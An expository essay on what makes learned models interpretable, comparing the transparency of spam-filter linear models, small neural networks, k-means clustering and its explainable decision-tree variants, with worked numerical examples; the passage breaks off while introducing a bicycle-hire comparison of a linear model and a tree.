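# What makes a learned model interpretable: knowing the algorithm and understanding the learned features

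## What there is to understand in a model that has learned

In machine learning, interpretability is how well people can understand a model that has learned from data. A computer sets the numbers in such a model from examples, whereas an ordinary programmer would write out rules. Practitioners usually count a few older methods as interpretable: k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around centres; linear models, which add up weighted inputs; and decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests. They usually count deep neural networks, the models behind image recognition and chatbots, as opaque. The basis for this ranking is less clear. Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that many papers call a model interpretable without saying which idea they mean.

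Some of the confusion comes from not specifying what is understood. Someone who says "I understand decision trees" may mean that they understand the procedure that grows a tree, one particular tree, or why the procedure grew that tree rather than another.

### Algorithm, model and feature

A spam filter is enough to separate these. Suppose someone has a pile of old emails, each marked as spam or not, and describes every email by three numbers: how often the word "free" occurs, how many links there are, and whether the sender is in the address book (1 for yes, 0 for no). The filter multiplies each number by a weight and adds a constant:

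score = w₁ × free + w₂ × links + w₃ × known + c

The *learning algorithm* is the procedure that finds the three weights and the constant from the old emails. The *trained model* is the resulting function, with those numbers fixed. Say the weights are 0.8 for each "free", 0.5 for each link and −3 for a known sender, the constant is −1, and the filter marks an email as spam when the score is above zero. A stranger's email with two "free"s and three links scores 1.6 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.1 and goes to the spam folder. The same email from a known sender scores −0.9 and gets through.

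A *feature* is a quantity that a model computes from its input and uses in later steps. This filter has three, and a person chose all of them. (Statisticians often call any input to a model a feature, for roughly this reason: somebody has already computed it from something rawer.)

Gradient descent, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, can find the filter's four numbers. It starts from arbitrary values, say all zero, and turns each score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so every email starts at p = 0.5. The stranger's email is in fact spam. Gradient descent calculates how the error on this email would change if each number went up slightly, then moves all four a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the right answer, this step adds to each weight the step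 size times (y − p) times that weight's input, where y is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on "free" rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1, the weight on links by 0.15, and the constant by 0.05. The weight on known senders stays at zero because its input was zero. The email's score is now 0.7 and its probability of spam about 0.67. The algorithm repeats this over many emails until the error stops falling.

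A neural network stacks many such sums in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, which in many networks just replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Without the fixed function, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. The layers between the input and the answer are called hidden layers. Gradient descent trains all the layers as it trained the filter, with more calculus to carry the error back through them.

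Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, printed a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden layers of three units each. For a = −85 and b = −17, the first unit computes −2.42 × −85 + 0 × −17 + 0.84 = 206.54. The second unit's total is 16.42. The third's is −112.91, and because that is negative, its activation is zero. In the next layer all three totals are negative, so all three activations are zero and the output unit's total is just its constant, −4.78. That converts to a probability of under 1%, so the answer is "No".

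If the spam filter becomes a network of this sort, fed with the counts of thousands of words, training forms the intermediate features and nobody chooses them any more. This is called feature learning. One hidden unit might become active on emails that combine words about money with words that convey urgency, while another might respond to a mixture that no one has a word for.

There are now four things to ask about any model that has learned:

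1. How does the algorithm learn?
2. What function does the trained model compute?
3. What do its features stand for, and how does the model compute them?
4. Why did training produce those features?

For the filter with three inputs, all four questions have quick answers. The update rule above is the algorithm, and the formula with its numbers filled in is the function. The features stand for what their names suggest, and they exist because somebody typed them in. The weight on known senders is −3 because acquaintances seldom sent spam in the old emails. With the network, we can have some of these answers without the others. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, SE Gyges describes gradient descent as a search in which people know what problem they set and that the search found some solution, but mostly do not know what the solution is.

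Philosophers have made some of the same distinctions. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) separates understanding how training produces a model from understanding the trained model, and separates the trained model's inner workings from the function it computes. He studies only the function because, he argues, nobody understands a model without knowing at least roughly what it does. That seems right as a minimum requirement, but someone could meet it without understanding any of the model's features.

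### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three notions of transparency, one for the whole model, one for its parts and one for the learning algorithm.

*Simulatability* is the strictest form of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the computation needed for a single prediction, and that the two can differ greatly. A decision tree may have a huge number of branches but only a short path from its root to any one answer.

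Slack and colleagues measured this with 1,000 people recruited online. The participants ran small decision trees, logistic regressions (the kind of weighted-sum model in the spam filter) and neural networks on given inputs, which took only arithmetic. They then had to give the answer for a slightly altered input, with their earlier working in front of them. As a measure of effort, the researchers counted the operations that a computer performs on the same input. On one tree, an input that stopped halfway down took 17 operations and one that went twice as deep took 32. As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes, and on the largest networks they could no longer do the task. They did better on trees and logistic regressions than on networks. This doesn't establish that networks are harder in themselves, because a network needs more operations than a logistic regression on the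 same inputs, and that difference in size explains the result at least as well.

*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a decision-tree node that picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The small network above fails this requirement completely, because a and b stand for nothing. Its data were synthetic so that no participant could bring in outside knowledge. A participant could run the entire model correctly, but it had no subject matter for them to understand.

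The opposite case is a linear spam filter with a separate weight for each of 100,000 words. Each weight shows how strongly its word counts towards spam, but no one could hold all of them in mind. Even a single weight needs careful interpretation. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. People in those groups are more likely both to get the vaccine and to fall ill, so without those inputs the model can link vaccination to higher risk.

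*Algorithmic transparency* means that people understand how the learning algorithm behaves and what solution it reaches. For linear models, they understand the shape of the error surface, which is how the error varies with the weights, and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution even on data that nobody has seen yet. This remains true as inputs are added, so the 100,000-word filter is still algorithmically transparent even though it is no longer simulatable. A small decision tree can be simulatable without being algorithmically transparent. The usual methods grow a tree greedily from the top, one split at a time, and then prune it. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the resulting trees tend to be less accurate and less readable than they need to be, so a doctor who can follow such a tree still has no assurance that it is the best one available.

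So the common ranking, with linear models above deep networks, depends on which notion the speaker has in mind. Lipton accepts it for algorithmic transparency. For decomposability he thinks that it can reverse, because deep networks work on raw or lightly processed inputs that people recognise, while linear models often match their accuracy only after someone has engineered the inputs into quantities that no longer mean much to anyone. (He adds that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency.)

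### Familiarity and its rivals

According to the familiarity hypothesis, a learning method seems interpretable because people have long studied it and what it learns. On this view, k-means and linear regression seem interpretable because of decades of lectures, textbooks and daily use, and neural networks could come to seem just as interpretable after similar study and use.

This is a claim about how things seem, and it could be true for two different reasons. Long study may have given people real knowledge, such as what the method tends to find, how it fails, and what an odd result usually means. Or it may have made them comfortable with the method but taught them little.

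The hypothesis resembles an older view in the philosophy of science. The physicist P. W. Bridgman held that to explain something is to reduce it to elements "so familiar that we accept them as a matter of course". Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, rejects this for two reasons. Physics regularly explains familiar things by unfamiliar ones, as when it accounts for the reflection of light by electromagnetic waves. And people are familiar with radios and refrigerators without understanding why they behave as they do. Someone can likewise call a clustering routine a thousand times without understanding it. But this objection applies only to the familiarity of being used to something, not to the kind a repairman has from knowing how refrigerators work.

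Friedman also discusses N. R. Hanson's view, which is more favorable to the hypothesis. Hanson thought that a scientific theory starts out as a "black box", a mere device for calculation, becomes a "grey box" as its predictions succeed, and ends as a "glass box" once it has connected fields that had been separate. By then it has become a standard of what counts as intelligible, and the idea of understanding has changed. If Hanson was right about physics, something similar could have happened to linear regression. But in his account a theory advances because it predicts successfully and connects fields, not merely because time passes.

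People's own reports are weak evidence of how well they understand something. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) describes experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his co-authors which suggest that ordinary people routinely overestimate how deeply they understand things, and it argues that scientists may do so too. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) also treat the sense of understanding as a poor guide, and abilities as a better one, such as the ability to infer correctly what would happen if something were different. By that standard, if familiarity with a method brings real understanding, as familiarity theorists hold, people who know the method well should predict its results better than people who do not.

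The hypothesis has three main rivals:

- **Size.** The interpretable models are the ones small enough to take in.
- **Mathematical form.** Some functions are easy to grasp whatever their history. Räz, for one, traces the graspability of linear models and trees to the form in which people can write or draw them.
- **Meaningful parts.** Inputs and intermediate quantities stand for things that people already know, and, as *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* argues, the labels can do much of the work.

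The spam filter helps to separate the effects of meaningful inputs, size, form and familiarity. If we remove the names of its inputs, it reads 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3x₃ − 1. The algorithm is as well known as before, and the size and form are unchanged, so anyone who now finds the filter harder to understand was relying on the meanings of the inputs. If we instead keep the names and extend the filter to 100,000 words, only size can account for a loss of understanding. Form is harder to isolate. Replacing the sum with a ten-unit network over the same three named inputs keeps the model small and its inputs meaningful, but fewer people are familiar with the new function, so form and familiarity change together. Real methods have the same problem on a larger scale. Those that have been studied for a long time also tend to be small and simple in form, with labelled parts, so a general impression that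 they are easier to understand is not enough to identify which of these properties is responsible.

Even size, the easiest of the rivals to measure, gives mixed results. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews studies in which smaller models were easier for people, and one by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people found larger models more understandable. These two researchers attribute an exception in their data to prior knowledge. Their participants knew little about contact lenses, and so had a harder time with complex models on that topic. If that is correct, familiarity with the model's subject matters, and years spent with the learning algorithm would not supply it.

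Gradient descent poses another problem for the hypothesis. The algorithm is very familiar, since students learn it early and its update rule fits on one line. If knowing the learning algorithm were enough, neural networks would already count as interpretable. The hypothesis therefore needs its second half, the long study of what the method *learns*, and the record of such study is much shorter for neural networks.

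### Short code and long weights

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) bases an argument on this gap between the learning algorithm and the network it produces. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people in the field understand those lines and teach students to understand them. The trained network has millions of weights. Anyone with the file has a complete description of the network and can inspect every weight and compute every activation, but Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

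Three years earlier, Lipton wrote that nobody understood how the training procedures for deep networks work. His disagreement with Lillicrap and Kording is mostly about the word "understand". They meant knowing what each line of the training code does, whereas algorithmic transparency concerns the solution the code will reach. A person can know exactly what every line does and still be unable to predict that solution, or whether it will be a good one.

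Lillicrap and Kording explain the gap by compressibility, meaning whether a short description can replace a long one and still work. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a policy of three rules is enough to never lose. Go has more than 10^(10^48) possible games. Counting only plausible play, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, there are about 10^1600, and a hint that halves that number still leaves about 10^1600. Nobody knows a compact way to state how good a Go position is, and Lillicrap and Kording think that the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, largely without success.

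Image-recognition networks are hard to understand because of what they have to know about the world. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns tend to hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No principle generates these facts, so a person or a network has to learn them piece by piece, and people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects in some such way. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had generally stalled at around 100,000 free parameters, and even those smaller networks were not readable. On this account, a trained network works mostly because it stores facts that cannot be expressed more briefly.

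According to the paper, a good description of how trained networks work would let people write code that constructs a powerful network directly, without training. Tic-tac-toe passes this test of understanding, since anyone can program the three rules, but nobody could do the same for Go or object recognition. The paper therefore advises neuroscientists to study the brain's learning rules, architecture and objective, which are compact, and to ask which of them would have produced the representations they find.

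One premise of this argument is that understanding requires a compact description, which Lillicrap and Kording qualify with "at least so far". Wilkenfeld defends something close to this premise in *Understanding as Compression*, which holds that to understand a thing is to have a small "kernel" of information about it and the ability to generate from that kernel whatever one needs to know. But the kernel only has to yield what one needs, which is a weaker demand than a short program that matches the full network's performance. Lillicrap and Kording grant as much when they allow that a rough model of human eye movements could be useful for prediction.

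The two main examples, Go and object recognition, also differ in what the model has to learn. The rules of Go fit on a page, and everything a strong player knows could be derived from them with an impractical amount of calculation, so the model has to learn a short route from the rules to good play. Facts about balloons can't be derived from any such rules, so an object recognition model has to learn the facts themselves.

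A model can also be understandable when the facts it stores have no shorter form. Suppose a spam filter keeps every old email and gives each new one the label of the most similar old one. This model is as large as the mailbox and no more compressible. Nobody could write it by hand without copying out the mailbox, so it fails the test. Yet most people would say they understand it perfectly well, because they know how it stores and uses the facts. For neural networks, we seem to lack this kind of knowledge about how the weights store facts and how later steps use them. The balloon argument does not show that such knowledge is out of reach.

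The test is more useful when it applies to part of a network, where the facts are few enough to write down. Researchers later applied it to the curve detectors of an image network by setting the weights by hand. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody who knew the methods then available would claim a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2, which were well-known networks for images, Go and language. They thought it might eventually be possible to understand a network trained on ImageNet, and that this would in any case be far easier than understanding a brain, because researchers have all the information about a network and can run any experiment on it. The study of how trained networks compute their outputs has since become its own field, mechanistic interpretability, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out what it has yet to solve.

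## K-means clustering

K-means sorts data points into k groups, where k is a number that the user picks in advance. Nobody labels the points, so the algorithm has only their coordinates to go on. Each group has a centre, and the aim is to place the k centres so that the points lie close to them. The measure of success is a cost:

cost = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

The sum is over all points x, c(x) is the centre nearest to x, and ‖x − c(x)‖² is the squared straight-line distance between them, found by squaring the difference in each coordinate and adding the results.

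Finding the centres with the lowest possible cost is NP-hard, as Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) note in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that does it quickly on every data set, and few people expect one. What most users run is Lloyd's algorithm, which begins with k starting centres and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
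2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

It stops when a round changes nothing.

Neither step can raise the cost. In the first, a point changes groups only if the new centre is nearer, so no term in the sum grows. The second relies on a fact about means. For n points with mean m, and any other location c,

Σ ‖x − c‖² = Σ ‖x − m‖² + n‖m − c‖²

so moving a centre from c to m lowers the cost by n times the squared distance it moves. There are only finitely many ways to divide the points into k groups, and (ties aside) the cost falls whenever the division changes. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier division and has to stop.

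Suppose k-means is run on the points 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, with two centres that start at 1 and 2. It assigns the point 1 to the first centre and the other points to the second. The sum of squared distances from the points to their centres is 0 + 0 + 1 + 64 + 81 + 100 = 246. The first centre stays at 1, and the second moves 5.6 to the mean of its five points, 7.6. This reduces the sum by 5 × 5.6² = 156.8, to 89.2. The points 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first centre, and reassigning them reduces the sum to 41.68. The centres then move to 2 and 11, which reduces the sum to 4, and no point switches again.

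### A bad place to stop

The algorithm reached a good clustering from a poor start in that example, but it doesn't always. Suppose instead that there are four points at the corners of a rectangle, (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1), and the centres start at (2,0) and (2,1). Each point is at squared distance 4 from one centre and 5 from the other, so the bottom two points go to the bottom centre and the top two to the top centre. The means of these pairs are (2,0) and (2,1), where the centres already are, so the algorithm stops with a total squared distance of 16. Centres at (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5) would give a total of 1.

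A bad start can make the result arbitrarily worse than the best clustering. If the rectangle is 100 wide, the same kind of start leaves k-means stuck at a sum of squared distances of 10,000, while the best possible sum is still 1.

K-means lacks part of what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. It provably stops, but unlike the training of a linear model, it can stop in different places depending on where it started. Training produced the centres (2,0) and (2,1) because somebody chose those points as the starting centres.

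Experienced users of k-means know that the result depends on the starting points, so they run it from many random starts and keep the result with the smallest total squared distance from points to their cluster centers. They also know that some failures occur from any start. The border between two k-means clusters is always straight (a flat plane, in more dimensions), so if the data form two interlocking crescents, k-means will cut across them. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) uses the crescents as a standard example of this failure. An experienced user can look at a scatter plot and predict when k-means will fail. This is the better kind of familiarity with an algorithm, and it counts as real understanding if we judge understanding by ability rather than feeling.

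### Why people can read the result

Suppose a supermarket clusters its customers by age and visits per month, and one centre is (30, 5). This is easy to read as a typical customer who is about thirty and comes roughly once a week. Apart from familiarity, three things make the model easy to interpret. It has few parts, only the k centres. The rule for using them is short, since each customer is assigned to the nearest centre. The centres also lie in the same space as the data, so each one looks like a possible data point and people can inspect it as they would a customer's data.

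As with the spam filter that lost the names of its inputs, we can remove the last of these, the meaning of the coordinates, and leave everything else unchanged. K-means uses only distances, which stay the same when the whole data set rotates. Suppose we rotate the data by replacing the two columns with 0.6 × age + 0.8 × visits and −0.8 × age + 0.6 × visits. If the starting centres are rotated in the same way, k-means will find exactly the same groups, with the same sum of squared distances to the centres. But the centre at (30, 5) is now at (22, −21), and someone who has only the rotated table cannot tell what those numbers mean.

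People who work with k-means sometimes deliberately reduce the number of dimensions in their data. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* that the data can be reduced to far fewer dimensions, a number that grows only with the logarithm of k, while keeping the clustering cost nearly the same. They say this destroys explainability, because the new dimensions are arbitrary mixtures of the old ones. The model becomes smaller but harder to interpret, so size alone doesn't determine interpretability.

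### When there are thousands of coordinates

K-means can also group newspaper articles into twenty clusters, based on how often each article uses each of 10,000 words. An article is in cluster 7 because centre 7 is the nearest. That explanation is complete and correct, but it doesn't show which words mattered. Checking it by hand takes 200,000 subtractions, one for each word at each centre.

In their 2025 review *Explainable clustering*, Dewoprabowo, Stefanus and Saptawijaya use a term usually applied to neural networks, writing of the "black-box" nature of k-means in high-dimensional spaces. According to *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021), it is not easy for a human to figure out which cluster a point belongs to. These are experts' judgements rather than measurements of how people perform, and they come from papers about remedies for the problem. Still,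 these researchers know Lloyd's algorithm well, and they don't think that knowing it makes the clusters readable.

The number of coordinates can't be the only obstacle, though. The mean of several hundred handwritten 3s, in images of 28 by 28 pixels, is a list of 784 numbers, and anyone who sees it displayed as a picture recognises a blurred 3. Nobody has that kind of help with 10,000 word counts. (Listing the heaviest words of each centre gets part of the way.)

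The best-studied remedy, proposed by Dasgupta and colleagues in 2020, is to replace the clusters with similar ones that a small decision tree can describe. Each internal node of their threshold tree tests one coordinate, for instance whether age is at most 40, and each of the k leaves is a cluster. A point's path through the tree explains its cluster assignment, and it has at most k − 1 tests however many coordinates there are.

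Their algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization, begins with ordinary k-means centres. At each node it considers every cut, defined by a coordinate and a threshold, that leaves at least one centre on each side. It picks the cut with the fewest mistakes, which are points separated from their own centre. It then sets those points aside and repeats the procedure on both sides until every leaf holds one centre.

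Labeling the points with k-means and then training a standard decision tree on those labels can give a poor clustering, because standard tree learners look for cuts that sort the most points. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with three clusters: 500 points around (−2, 0), another 500 around (2, 0), and two points far above them at (−2, v) and (2, v). ID3, a standard learner, first separates the two big groups, which also splits the distant pair. If the tree can have only three leaves, at least one of the distant points must then share a leaf with one of the big groups, and the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centers grows without limit as v does. Cutting off the distant pair first avoids this.

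### The price of a simple explanation

A tree of this kind usually has a higher k-means cost than the clusters it replaces. Consider the points (0,1,1), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) and their negatives. The best two clusters are the three positive points and the three negative ones, with a cost of 4. But in each coordinate, one positive point and one negative point are both 0, so a threshold on any single coordinate puts at least one point on the wrong side. Splitting the first coordinate at ½, for instance, groups (0,1,1) with the negative points and raises the cost to 7.5. No other threshold does better. With more coordinates, the same construction pushes the ratio of the tree's cost to the best clustering's cost towards 3. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that for two clusters, some single threshold always keeps this ratio to 4 or less.

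The *price of explainability* is the worst-case ratio of the k-means objective for the best threshold tree to that for the best unrestricted clustering. In the first bounds for k clusters, the 2020 algorithm guaranteed a price of at most about k², while known example data showed that the price had to be at least about log k.

Gupta and colleagues closed the gap for k-medians, a close relative of k-means that adds up absolute coordinate differences instead of squared ones. They showed that the price of explainability is at most 1 + H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k−1), and that for large k no algorithm can do noticeably better. The bound is about 3.8 for ten clusters and 6.2 for a hundred. A method achieves it by picking cuts at random from those that separate some of the remaining centres.

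The sum in H comes from rare mistakes that assign a point to a distant centre. Suppose that a point is 1 unit from its own centre and a huge distance D from each of the others, and that the centres lie along separate axes. Each random cut separates the point from one centre, with a probability proportional to that centre's distance. When j far centres remain, the chance that the next cut separates the point from its own centre is about 1/(jD). If that happens, the point ends up with a centre at distance D, so this stage adds about 1/j to its expected distance. Adding up the stages gives H. The hard part of the proof was to show that no other arrangement of centres is worse.

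For k-means itself, requiring a tree can worsen the clustering by a much larger factor. This factor grows at least in proportion to k and at most in proportion to k ln ln k, and ln ln k is still below 2 at a thousand clusters. Gupta and colleagues also showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tree within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best one. So even when a good simple explanation of the data exists, it may be infeasible to find.

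Worst cases are often unlike real data. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that when clusters have light tails (few points lie far from their cluster's center), the price of explainability is usually close to 1, even with many clusters. Argov and Wagner's experiments are less encouraging. They measured how well threshold trees reproduce the k-means clusters they are supposed to explain, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. The figures below are for trees built with Esfandiari, Mirrokni and Narayanan's refinement of the 2020 algorithm.

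| Data set | Coordinates | Classes in the data | Agreement with k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 3 | 0.77 |
| E. coli proteins | 7 | 8 | 0.87 |
| Dry beans | 16 | 7 | 0.78 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2 | 1.00 |
| MNIST digits | 512 | 10 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 512 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Newsgroup posts | 768 | 20 | 0.16 |

On the newsgroup posts, the tree's clustering bears little resemblance to the one k-means found. The last three data sets have a further problem because their coordinates are outputs of large pretrained neural networks rather than pixels or words. Each split in the tree would test something like whether coordinate 317 exceeds 0.02. Although the tree is small and simple in form, nobody knows what these tests mean.

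Decision trees can reproduce k-means clusters exactly if their splits can use weighted sums of many coordinates, as Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán showed in 2022. Argov and Wagner remark that this arguably makes the clustering less explainable, which seems right, since people were trying to avoid those weighted sums.

*SpEx* fits trees to clusterings that have no centres. It links all points of the same cluster in a graph and looks for thresholds that cut few links relative to the size of the parts. *Interpretable clustering via optimal multi-way decision trees* (2026) uses trees whose nodes can have more than two branches, and describes research that directly addresses the interpretability of clusters as limited. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*, reports that an AI research agent found a way to reach the 1 + H bound for k-medians without random choices if either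 the number of clusters or the number of dimensions is fixed. The agent also produced versions that protect the privacy of the people in the data. Other AI agents reviewed the proofs, but no proof checker has verified them.

### K-means as a neural network

K-means on many coordinates may be about as opaque as a neural network. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019) shows that a k-means model can also be written as a neural network by rearranging its formula.

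A point x belongs to cluster c if it is closer to the centre μ_c than to every rival centre μ_k. So take the difference between the two squared distances:

h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖²

Both terms contain ‖x‖² when multiplied out, and it cancels. What remains is

h_k = 2(μ_c − μ_k)·x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant, exactly what a unit in a neural network computes. The first layer has one such unit for each rival. The second layer takes the smallest of the results, and x is in cluster c if that is above zero.

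With the centres 2 and 11 from the first example, the unit for the cluster centred at 2 has the weight 2 × (2 − 11) = −18 and the constant 121 − 4 = 117. For the point 3, it gives 117 − 54 = 63, which equals 8² − 1², the squared distance to 11 minus the squared distance to 2. The output is zero at 6.5, halfway between the centres. A third centre at 20 would add a unit with the weight −36 and the constant 396, which gives 288 for the same point. The smaller of the two outputs, 63, is positive, so 3 stays in the cluster centred at 2.

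Kauffmann and colleagues did this to borrow a technique for explaining networks, which passes the final score backwards and divides it among the inputs. They object that looking at a cluster's typical members, as people usually do, doesn't show which coordinates made them typical. On the rectangle, with the good centres (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.5), the point (0, 1) scores 16 for the left-hand cluster. Each coordinate contributes its weight times its signed distance from the midpoint between the centres. The horizontal coordinate contributes −8 × (0 − 2) = 16 and the vertical one 0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0, so only the horizontal position puts the point in the left-hand cluster. Unlike a threshold tree, this method explains the actual k-means clusters, but only one point at a time. For the newspaper article it returns 10,000 contributions, although most may be tiny.

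The rewriting also bears on the claim that mathematical form decides what people can understand. The same function is easier to grasp as "go to the nearest centre" than as a table of weights, partly because the table contains less information. If the centres were at (0, 7) and (4, 7), the weights would still be −8 and 0 and the constant 16, because the height they share doesn't affect which centre is nearer. Somebody who had only the network could predict every assignment but could not find out where the centres are. People who say they understand a k-means model often mean that they know its centres, which can't always be recovered from the function it computes.

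Kauffmann and colleagues calculated their network's weights from known cluster centres. Networks trained by gradient descent usually have no such centres to refer back to, so this work does not make neural networks in general interpretable.

### Edges from small patches of photographs

K-means has also been used to learn features, and for a short time it was among the best methods for doing so. Around 2010, researchers were building image classifiers by training several layers of features on unlabelled pictures, one layer at a time, with increasingly elaborate algorithms. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) tested how well a single layer could perform, using k-means as one of four algorithms to train it.

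They cut random patches out of photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels with three colours is a point with 108 coordinates. They evened out the brightness and contrast of each patch and then "whitened" the data, transforming it so that the coordinates no longer correlate. In raw photographs, neighbouring pixels are nearly always similar. K-means then found up to 1,600 centres in the main experiments.

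To describe a new patch, they measured its distance to every centre. Feature k was the average of these distances minus the distance to centre k, or zero if that was negative. For example, if a patch is at distances 2, 3 and 7 from three centres, the average is 4 and the features are 2, 1 and 0. They computed these features at every position in the picture and added them up within each quarter, which gave four totals per centre. They then used labelled pictures to train a linear classifier on these totals.

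This reached 79.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, both higher than any previously published result. A comparison table in *Online Representation Learning with Single and Multi-layer Hebbian Networks for Image Classification* (2017) lists about 4,000 centres for the CIFAR-10 result. By the end of 2013, the best methods that trained on labels throughout had passed 90% on CIFAR-10, according to *Unsupervised feature learning by augmenting single images* (2013).

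Many of the centres looked like edges when displayed as small images. Each of these showed a short, sharp boundary between light and dark at some angle, much like the edge detectors in trained image networks. The other algorithms learned very similar features, including a sparse autoencoder, a type of network that researchers now use to study the internals of language models. When Coates and colleagues skipped the whitening, k-means no longer produced sharp edges. In these experiments, the features therefore depended more on how the data was prepared than on which algorithm was used. A person could know everything about Lloyd's two steps and still not expect edges, because the explanation lies mostly in the statistics of photographs.

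It isn't clear how much k-means contributed to the accuracy. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) found that randomly chosen patches worked just as well as trained centres, and that the method of turning distances into features mattered more. *Representation Learning* (2012) conjectures that such a simple method was enough because patches of 6 by 6 pixels have few dimensions compared with a whole picture, so a large collection may contain an example of nearly every edge that can occur in one. If so, the method would work less well on bigger patches, which can vary in many more ways.

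Some later work used much more data and learned features more complex than edges. In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates, Karpathy and Ng combined k-means with a second clustering algorithm and learned 150,000 features from tens of millions of pictures. Some of these features responded to human faces even when the faces moved or changed size.

Every feature in the 2011 classifier has a plain meaning: similarity to a patch that anyone can look at. But 1,600 centres produce 6,400 totals per picture, and a linear classifier with a separate weight on each total for each of ten classes has 64,000 weights. The classifier is nearly as decomposable as the small spam filter but far from simulatable, since nobody could tell from the list of patches why it labels a certain picture a frog.

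### Clustering a network's own activations

*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) introduced DeepCluster, which uses k-means to train a deep network. The network processes a large set of unlabelled pictures, and k-means groups the pictures by the activations they produce. Training then uses the group numbers as labels and adjusts the network's weights to predict them. K-means regroups the pictures by their new activations, and the cycle repeats.

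This works even though the first labels come from a network with random weights. The informal notes *Deep Clustering* repeat the original paper's explanation. A classifier trained on the late-layer activations of a random network gets 12% right on ImageNet, where guessing would get 0.1%. Random weights therefore preserve some of what distinguishes one picture from another, so the first clusters are slightly better than chance, and training can build on them. The notes report that the finished network had features people could interpret, even though it was trained without human labels.

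DeepCluster uses the same k-means algorithm that Coates and colleagues ran on image patches. Their centres were themselves patches and could be displayed, but a DeepCluster centre is an average of activations and has no visual form. Training also changes the activation space between rounds of clustering. People can still look at the images assigned to a centre and may notice that they all show dogs or all have a blue background. But to explain why the network places those images close together, they need to know what the activations represent, which they can't learn from understanding k-means. Kauffmann and colleagues extended their method to deep clustering models, tracing a cluster assignment back through the network to individual pixels. This can show that a cluster depends on the background instead of the dog, but it doesn't explain what the intermediate layers compute.

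## Linear models and decision trees

People can read a k-means centre as a typical data point. Linear models and decision trees have no such centres, so people must understand them another way. Räz looks to their mathematical form to explain how, and concludes that the two are interpretable in different ways.

### Two models of the same data

Suppose a bicycle hire shop records the temperature, whether it rained, and whether it was a weekend. The table shows its data for eight days, with the predictions of a linear model and a decision tree fitted to that data.

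| Temperature | Rain | Weekend | Bicycles hired | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | no | no | 50 | 65 | 55 |
| 10° | no | yes | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| 20° | no | no | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| 20° | no | yes | 100 | 85 | 95 |
| 10° | yes | no | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| 10° | yes | yes | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 20° | yes | no | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| 20° | yes | yes | 20 | 35 | 15 |

The linear model with the smallest total squared error is

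hires = 40 + 2.5 × temperature − 50 × rain − 5 × weekend

where rain and weekend are 1 for yes and 0 for no.

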